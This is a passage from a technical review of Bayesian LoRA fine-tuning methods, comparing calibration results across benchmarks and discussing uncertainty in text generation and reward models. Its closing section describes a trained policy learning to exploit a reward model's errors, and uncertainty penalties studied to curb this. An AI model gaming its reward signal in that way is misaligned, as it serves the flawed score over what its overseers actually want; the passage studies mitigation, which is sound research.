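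On a two-option task, a model with accuracy a that always states confidence a has a Brier score of 2a(1 − a), which is 0.353 at BLoB's accuracy and 0.365 at the scaled adapter's. BLoB's confidence was therefore somewhat more useful than a constant confidence, but the scaled adapter's was not.

### The image tasks

The new image tasks were meant to show the differences between the methods more clearly. The table gives the NLL for Qwen3-VL 8B, which accepts images and text.

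| Method | SLAKE | MMStar | MathVerse | SymbolicRegressionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE adapter | 0.98 | 4.29 | 4.76 | 0.09 |
| MLE with temperature scaling | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.72 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 0.13 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.32 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| BLoB | 0.28 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.10 |
| ScalaBL | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| TFB | 0.58 | 3.15 | 3.18 | 0.09 |

Temperature scaling did better than BLoB on all four tasks. It did about as well as ScalaBL on SLAKE and MMStar, and slightly worse on MathVerse.

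In these results, the degree of overfitting predicts the benefit of Bayesian methods better than the gain in accuracy from fine-tuning does. SymbolicRegressionQA and Circuit Logic had the largest gains in accuracy among the new tasks in the headroom comparison, yet the MLE adapter was already well calibrated on both. On Circuit Logic with Qwen3 8B, its NLL was 0.29, compared with 0.31 for BLoB and 0.36 for ScalaBL. Both tasks have 10,000 training questions. On MathVerse, which has only 1,465, the Bayesian methods greatly improved the NLL even though fine-tuning barely raised accuracy.

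### LoRA ensembles

An ensemble of independently trained adapters is the most direct alternative to a posterior. With three adapters, Yang and colleagues raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2% on ARC-Challenge and from 73.4% to 75.0% on the medium Winogrande set. The ensemble had a smaller effect on overconfidence. Because the adapters start from the same pretrained model and are trained on the same answers, they may all become extremely confident in the same wrong answer. Averaging their predictions would not lower that confidence, although temperature scaling can.

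Ensembles did better with larger base models. On OpenBookQA with Qwen3 14B, the ensemble of ten had the lowest NLL and the highest accuracy, 95.7% compared with 94.6% for a single MLE adapter.

Ensembles may also perform better than the benchmark suggests. On SymbolicRegressionQA, the ensemble's NLL was 0.13, compared with an average of 0.09 for single MLE adapters. Averaging the members' probabilities cannot raise NLL above the members' average, so the ten members must have been worse on average than the single adapters. Samplawski and colleagues trained the members in parallel, and some difference in that procedure may have made their training less effective.

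### Unfamiliar subjects

A posterior could do better than a fixed temperature on unfamiliar questions, because the adapters drawn from it may disagree more about them. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions, then measuring NLL on other question sets.

| Test set | MLE adapter | Ensemble of three | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
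| ARC-Challenge | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| College chemistry | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| College physics | 1.66 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.46 |

BLoB did well on the two ARC sets, which resemble the training questions. On college chemistry and physics, both the ensemble and Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than BLoB. Uniform guessing among four options gives an NLL of 1.39, so BLoB's probabilities were no better than guessing on chemistry and worse on physics. BLoB had the lowest ECE on chemistry, at 9.8%, but on physics its ECE was 18.3%, higher than Laplace-LoRA's 13.9%.

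The ensemble's figures need some caution, because Wang and colleagues swap the OpenBookQA results of the ensemble and the MAP adapter between two tables. The labels in the shifted columns are probably right. If they were swapped, the MAP adapter would do much better than the MLE adapter, which its slight weight decay could hardly explain.

Yang and colleagues found a similar limit with their own adapters. Laplace-LoRA lowered the NLL from 2.19 to 1.58 on engineering, from 2.12 to 1.74 on law and from 2.09 to 1.50 on health, but all three values were still worse than that of uniform guessing.

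Neither of these comparisons includes temperature scaling, but Samplawski and colleagues included it when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3. They trained on OpenBookQA and tested on the biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics questions from a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test. The table gives the NLL averaged over the five subjects.

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
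|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE adapter | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| MLE with temperature scaling | 1.26 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.55 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.46 | 1.23 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| BLoB | 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ScalaBL | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| TFB | 1.43 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL on the three largest models, although its temperature was fitted only on OpenBookQA questions. It was still poorly calibrated on the new subjects, where its ECE with the 8B model averaged 12.6%, up from 3.3% on OpenBookQA. BLoB's ECE rose more, from 3.3% to 14.9%, so its posterior did not lower confidence enough on these unfamiliar subjects to beat a fixed temperature. One likely reason is that many errors on these subjects come from gaps in the frozen model's knowledge,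 which the posterior does not cover.

### Changes in the form of the question

Every circuit diagram in Circuit Logic has an equivalent logical formula, so an adapter can be trained on one form and tested on the same kind of problem in the other. Samplawski and colleagues report that adapters generally transferred well from diagrams to formulas but not the other way. The MLE adapter for Qwen3 4B was an exception, scoring only 66.0% on formulas after training on diagrams.

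When trained on formulas, this 4B adapter answered 61.3% of the diagram questions correctly in every run. That is probably the share of the more common answer, which would mean it gave the same answer to every question. Temperature scaling made its confidence estimates worse, raising the NLL from 0.77 to 0.85. The adapter may have been slightly underconfident on familiar formulas, in which case the fitted temperature would have sharpened its predictions on diagrams too. BLoB and TFB did better, with NLLs of 0.68 and 0.65.

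In transfer from formulas to diagrams with the 8B model, BLoB reached 74.0% accuracy and an NLL of 0.58, compared with 64.5% and 0.62 for the MLE adapter. This result favors Bayesian adapters more than the MMLU test did, but the improvement was not consistent. In transfer from diagrams to formulas, BLoB raised the 4B model's accuracy from 66.0% to 80.3% but lowered the 1.7B model's from 78.4% to 66.4%.

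### Noisy medical images

Samplawski and colleagues also tested the methods on poor-quality images by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the SLAKE test images, up to a level of 128 on the 0–255 brightness scale. Accuracy fell and NLL rose for every method. At the highest noise level, the average entropy of wrong predictions stayed low for MLE and MAP adapters, which means that they still assigned high probability to their wrong answers. It was much higher for BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA, and temperature scaling was again competitive.

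High entropy on wrong answers is desirable, but a model could get the highest possible score without recognising bad images, by giving every answer a probability of 50%. A stronger test would check whether entropy rises with noise and is higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Samplawski and colleagues ran the procedure described earlier on SymbolicRegressionQA with Qwen3-VL 8B, starting with ten labelled examples. In each round, they trained for 1,000 steps and chose ten more examples to label from 1,000 random candidates.

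All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by deep ensembles and TFB, while BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's few random factors act as useful regularisation when data are scarce. They suspect that Laplace-LoRA failed because such small training sets give a poor estimate of the curvature.

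This is the benchmark's clearest result in favour of Bayesian adapters, but it combines two effects. A method can reach a lower NLL because it chose more informative examples or because it makes better-calibrated predictions from any small training set. The earlier Winogrande results show that the second effect alone can be large. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the same kind of adapter on the examples each method chose and on a random selection.

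Temperature scaling is also poorly suited to active learning because it needs held-out labels. SymbolicRegressionQA has 1,000 held-out questions for fitting the temperature, a hundred times as many as in the first training set.

### What one temperature cannot do

Temperature scaling always needs some held-out labels, but usually not many. Suppose a correctly scaled model states 80% confidence on every two-option question, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39 between the logits. With n held-out questions, the relative standard error of 1/T is then about

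1/√(n · 0.8 · 0.2 · 1.39²) ≈ 1/√(0.31n)

With 100 questions this is 18%, enough to turn 80% confidence into 76% or 84%. With 500 it is 8%, and the range narrows to 78–82%. Setting aside 100 questions uses most of a set of 160, but only a small part of a set of several thousand.

Temperature scaling has other limits that more labels cannot remove. It cannot help a model decide which two-option questions to decline, because it leaves their order of confidence unchanged. With more options, the order can change, but only as a side effect that the fine-tuning data does not determine. Suppose a model answers two four-option questions. On the first, the top option's logit is 1 above one rival's, and the other two are far behind. On the second, the top option's logit is 2.5 above those of all three rivals. At T = 1 the model is more confident on the second question, 80% compared with 73%. At T =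 2 it is more confident on the first, 62% compared with 54%.

A scaled adapter also provides no weight samples to compare, so it cannot tell an ambiguous question from a lack of training data.

Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues point out that Laplace-LoRA and TFB, unlike most calibration methods, can work without a labelled held-out set. This is an advantage when the methods work as intended, but other groups often got poor calibration from Laplace-LoRA, and TFB left much of the overconfidence in place on small training sets. Anyone checking whether a Bayesian adapter is well calibrated on a new task needs labelled questions, and could use some of them to fit a temperature.

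Samplawski and colleagues similarly consider it simpler to get a well-calibrated classifier by collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling. They see more promise for Bayesian methods where the base model has little relevant knowledge and training data are scarce, and for tasks such as choosing data.

Temperature scaling can also be applied to the averaged predictions of a posterior or an ensemble. The benchmark applies temperature scaling only to MLE adapters, so it compares one calibrated method with several uncalibrated ones. A fairer test would scale every method on the same held-out questions, as Ashukha and colleagues recommended in 2020, and then compare NLL and how each method ranks its answers.

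## What changes when the model writes text or scores answers?

Almost all the evidence on Bayesian adapters comes from questions with one-token answers. When a model writes a longer answer, there are two ways to average over the posterior, and disagreement about wording mixes with disagreement about facts. A reward model, which scores finished answers, avoids the averaging problem because it outputs a single number.

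### Why researchers test one-token answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to evaluate. One forward pass per weight sample gives the probability of every possible answer, and a program can compare the chosen letter with the correct one. When the model writes text, there are too many possible outputs to list. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens. Several may be equally correct, and someone has to judge whether the model's text is right. Long outputs also need far more memory, because each weight sample has its own key-value cache.

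Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokUR* that researchers had tested Bayesian language models mainly on classification and had not shown that the methods generalise to long answers. The *TokUR* team includes all five developers of BLoB, so this assessment covers their own earlier work. Wieczorek and colleagues also left text generation to future work when they introduced Calibrated Variance Propagation.

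### One adapter per answer or one per token

A weight sample represents one hypothesis about the right adapter. To find out what that hypothesis implies for a whole answer, the model has to use the same weights from the first token to the last. Sequence-level averaging does this. It multiplies the token probabilities within each weight sample and then averages the products:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, θₙ)

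Token-level averaging reverses the order, averaging over the weight samples at every token and then multiplying the averages:

p(y | x, D) ≈ Πₜ (1/N) Σₙ p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, θₙ)

The two formulas agree for a one-token answer but generally not for longer ones. Suppose the answer is a year written as two tokens. Under the first weight sample, the first token is "19" with probability 90% and "18" with probability 10%. The second token is "12" with probability 90% and "47" with probability 10%, whichever token came first. The second weight sample swaps the two probabilities at each position.

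| Year | First sample | Second sample | Sequence-level average | Token-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |
| 1847 | 1% | 81% | 41% | 25% |
| 1947 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| 1812 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |

Token-level averaging assigns 1947 and 1812 a combined probability of 50%, although both adapters give these years a low probability. This happens because the averaging combines the first half of one adapter's answer with the second half of the other's.

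Zhang and colleagues use token-level averaging because, they argue, the sequence-level version is incompatible with generating text one token at a time. But a program can generate from the sequence-level distribution in this way if it gives each weight sample a weight proportional to the probability of the text so far:

wₙ ∝ Πₛ₍ₛ<ₜ₎ p(yₛ | x, y₁…yₛ₋₁, θₙ)

In the example, once the first token is "19", the two samples have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The next token is "12" with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82%, so the two tokens together have probability 50% · 82% = 41%, which is correct. An even simpler method is to draw one adapter at random and write the whole answer with it.

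If one sample of the adapter weights has a mean log-probability per token 0.05 higher than another's, it counts about 22,000 times as much in the average after 200 tokens. In long texts, an average over ten samples can therefore soon depend almost entirely on one of them, which makes the estimated probability of the next token unreliable.

The choice also affects the measured disagreement between adapters. In the example, the mutual information between the whole year and the choice of adapter is 0.74 bits. The token-level calculation gives 0.53 bits per token, or 1.06 in total, even though identifying one of two equally likely adapters provides at most 1 bit. Over hundreds of tokens, the token-level sum can far exceed this limit, so long answers may appear more uncertain just because they are long.

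### Wording and facts

Adapters can assign different probabilities to tokens even when their answers state the same fact. Suppose one adapter starts its answer with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "The" 10% of the time, and another does the reverse, but both always name Canberra as the capital of Australia. The first token still has a mutual information of 0.53 bits, the same as in the example with the years.

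Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed this in 2023 with semantic entropy, which is computed by generating several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. With a posterior over adapter weights, one could generate ten answers from each of ten sampled adapters and compare how often each meaning occurs, but this would require a hundred answers per question. Grouping is easy in mathematics because a program can compare the final answers.

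### Bayesian-LoRA on running text and mathematics

Scoring existing text is simpler than generating it, since every weight sample receives the same tokens. On the WikiText-2 test set, *Bayesian-LoRA* reports a per-token NLL of 1.75 for ordinary LoRA, 1.71 for its own method with one weight sample and 1.66 with two. Dropout with four samples reached 1.70. The ECE fell only from 1.48% to 1.41% with two samples, but it fell from 1.60% to 1.26% on the 5% of tokens where the ordinary adapter was most uncertain.

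A second experiment fine-tuned two Qwen models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smaller model has 14 billion weights, and the larger has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The table gives the NLL and ECE over the reasoning, along with the share of correct final answers. Bayesian-LoRA averages four weight samples and BLoB averages ten.

| Method | 14B: NLL | ECE | Accuracy | 30B: NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
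|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.17 | 12.2 | 49.8 | 1.10 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.96 | 10.7 | 49.9 | 1.02 | 8.9 | 61.7 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.81 | 7.1 | 49.8 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 61.8 |
| BLoB | 1.21 | 8.4 | 47.2 | 0.99 | 7.2 | 60.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.51 | 5.8 | 51.1 | 0.72 | 6.3 | 61.9 |

These results favour the Bayesian methods much more than the question-answering tests did. With the 14B model, temperature scaling achieved only 12% of Bayesian-LoRA's reduction in NLL. Laplace-LoRA, which adds variance to a trained adapter, achieved most of that reduction. Either the overconfidence varied greatly between tokens, which a single temperature cannot correct, or the temperature was poorly fitted.

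The scores are hard to interpret. *Bayesian-LoRA* does not define how it computes NLL and ECE for reasoning, so the scored tokens could come from reference solutions or from the model's own. If they come from the model's own solutions, a low NLL could simply mean that the model writes more predictable text. The 14B model's accuracy is also surprisingly low. Zhang and colleagues measured 75.1% for the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, without fine-tuning, on a 500-problem subset of MATH. The prompt, the limit of 1,534 tokens per answer or the fine-tuning may have lowered the 14B model's accuracy.

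With Qwen3 14B, ordinary LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA each solved 24 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, and the base model solved 23. Bayesian-LoRA lowered the ECE over the reasoning from 11.3% to 5.3% and the NLL from 0.30 to 0.11.

Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated confidence in the final answer. If every token in a 300-token solution has a probability of 99%, that exact text has a probability of about 5%, but many other texts may reach the same result. For someone relying on the answer, a more useful test would compare the model's confidence in its final result with how often that result is right.

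### Weight noise during reasoning

TokUR tries to identify wrong solutions by measuring how weight noise affects each token. It needs no adapter and no fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues start from an instruction-tuned model and add noise to the query and key matrices in every attention layer:

W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

The columns of U′ are the eight strongest output directions of W₀, and the entries of ε are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise has the same form as TFB's, but no data determine which directions are uncertain, so the method is more a sensitivity test than a posterior. The researchers chose 0.1 after comparing how well different noise levels separated right solutions from wrong ones. With much less noise, the epistemic score was no better than the log-likelihood, and above about 0.2 the uncertainty rose sharply.

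In TokUR, the model first writes a solution with its original weights. TokUR then uses two weight samples to compute the total entropy at each token and splits it into expected entropy and mutual information. It scores the solution by summing over its tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove that this sum is an unbiased estimate of the uncertainty about the question if the solution is sampled at random from the model. Their main tests always pick the most probable token, so the proof does not cover those tests.

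The table shows how well each method tells wrong solutions from right ones for Llama 3.2 1B on three sets of mathematics problems, ordered from easiest to hardest. The figures are AUROCs in percent, where 50% is chance. "Length only" treats longer solutions as more uncertain, and DeepConf is an existing method that uses the log-probabilities of the top few tokens.

| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
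|---|---|---|---|
| TokUR total, summed | 75.1 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| TokUR epistemic, summed | 71.8 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| Log-likelihood, summed | 73.7 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Length only | 65.7 | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| TokUR total, mean per token | 70.9 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| TokUR epistemic, mean per token | 66.0 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| Log-likelihood, mean per token | 69.0 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| DeepConf | 75.7 | 71.8 | 71.7 |

*TokUR* mainly compares its summed scores, which reach 80.6% on MATH500, with the mean log-likelihood per token, which reaches 55.4%. When both scores are summed, the gap shrinks to about one percentage point, and ordinary log-likelihood needs no weight samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, the epistemic score reached 82.9% and the summed log-likelihood 81.4%. Length alone achieves most of this performance, because wrong solutions to hard problems tend to be longer.

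The per-token means reduce the effect of length. With them, the epistemic score was 6 to 8 points better than log-likelihood on the two harder sets, which suggests that weight noise adds some information. With the Qwen2.5 models, however, the expected entropy did better than the epistemic score on all three sets. Using only two weight samples may be one reason, since mutual information estimates from so few are noisy and too low.

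TokUR also did well on logic puzzles with Qwen2.5 3B. On zebra puzzles, its total uncertainty score reached an AUROC of 71%, while none of the four baselines exceeded 48%, though these did not include the summed log-likelihood. Results on factual text were mixed. FactScore splits a text into separate facts and checks each one, and 52.4% of the facts in this model's answers were right. The figure rose to 60.4% in the half of the answers with the lowest total uncertainty, but fell to 45.3% in the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty.

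### Uncertainty as a way to choose answers

Zhang and colleagues also used TokUR to choose among many solutions to the same problem. They kept the 10% with the best scores and took the most common final answer among them. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, a single solution was right 48.6% of the time. With 16 solutions, selection by epistemic uncertainty reached 52.4% and selection by mean log-likelihood reached 50.9%. With 256 solutions, the figures were 65.3% and 64.1%. The comparison does not include a plain majority vote over all the solutions, so it does not show how much the filtering contributes.

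Uncertainty can also guide a solution while the model writes it. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B wrote 16 partial solutions in parallel, and after each step a program copied promising ones and dropped others according to their scores. Accuracy on MATH500 was 28.9% with epistemic uncertainty as the score and 26.3% with log-likelihood, a gain the researchers call slight. A model can be consistently wrong, so low uncertainty is a limited substitute for a score trained on people's judgments.

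### Reward models and the penalty for uncertainty

A reward model provides such a score. It is usually a language model whose output layer produces one number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, using

p(y₁ is better than y₂) = sigmoid( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

They then train another model, called the policy, to write answers with high scores. The policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose a hundred answers are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average. Training a policy can make the overestimate larger, because the reward model's errors are largest on texts unlike any in the preference data, and the policy may produce such texts.

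A Bayesian reward model gives each answer a mean score r̄ and a standard deviation s. Developers can subtract a penalty for uncertainty and train the policy on r̄ − k·s or r̄ − k·s², where k sets the strength of the penalty. If one answer has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0, the second scores higher without a penalty. Using r̄ − k·s with k = 1, their scores become 1.8 and 1.6, so the first scores higher.

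Adapter posteriors are well suited to scoring answers. Each weight sample gives one score for the whole finished text, so there is no need to choose between token-level and sequence-level averaging. Linearisation needs one gradient g per answer instead of one for every possible token, and the variance of the score is s² = gᵀΣg, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the adapter weights.

Preference data only determine differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. If a change in the adapter raises all of a prompt's scores equally, the likelihood stays the same and only the prior limits the change. The resulting shared variance can hide differences in uncertainty between answers. For example, two answers with variances of 1 and 4 have standard deviations that differ by 1. Adding a shared, independent variance of 16 to both reduces that difference to 0.35, which weakens a penalty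 based on standard deviation. Measuring the variance of r(x, y) − r(x, y₀), where y₀ is a fixed reference answer, removes the shared variance.

The overall scale of Σ is partly arbitrary, so developers have to tune it together with k. The posterior is useful here if it assigns more variance to answers whose scores are less reliable.

### Experiments with Bayesian reward models

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2023), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues trained several LoRA reward models and encouraged their weight changes to differ. They penalised the policy for answers on which the reward models disagreed, and reported that this reduced exploitation of the scores. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models and reported that its uncertainty estimates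 reduced the same problem in best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n is an easier test than policy training, because the model that writes the answers does not change in response to the scores. Two years later, *Bayesian-LoRA* leaves reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work.

The penalty works only if the adapters disagree where the score is wrong. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs generalised better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Samples from an adapter posterior also differ only in fine-tuning, since they share the same frozen model. The posterior also cannot correct a bias in the labels,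 such as a consistent preference for confident answers, and more labels with that bias would only narrow the posterior.
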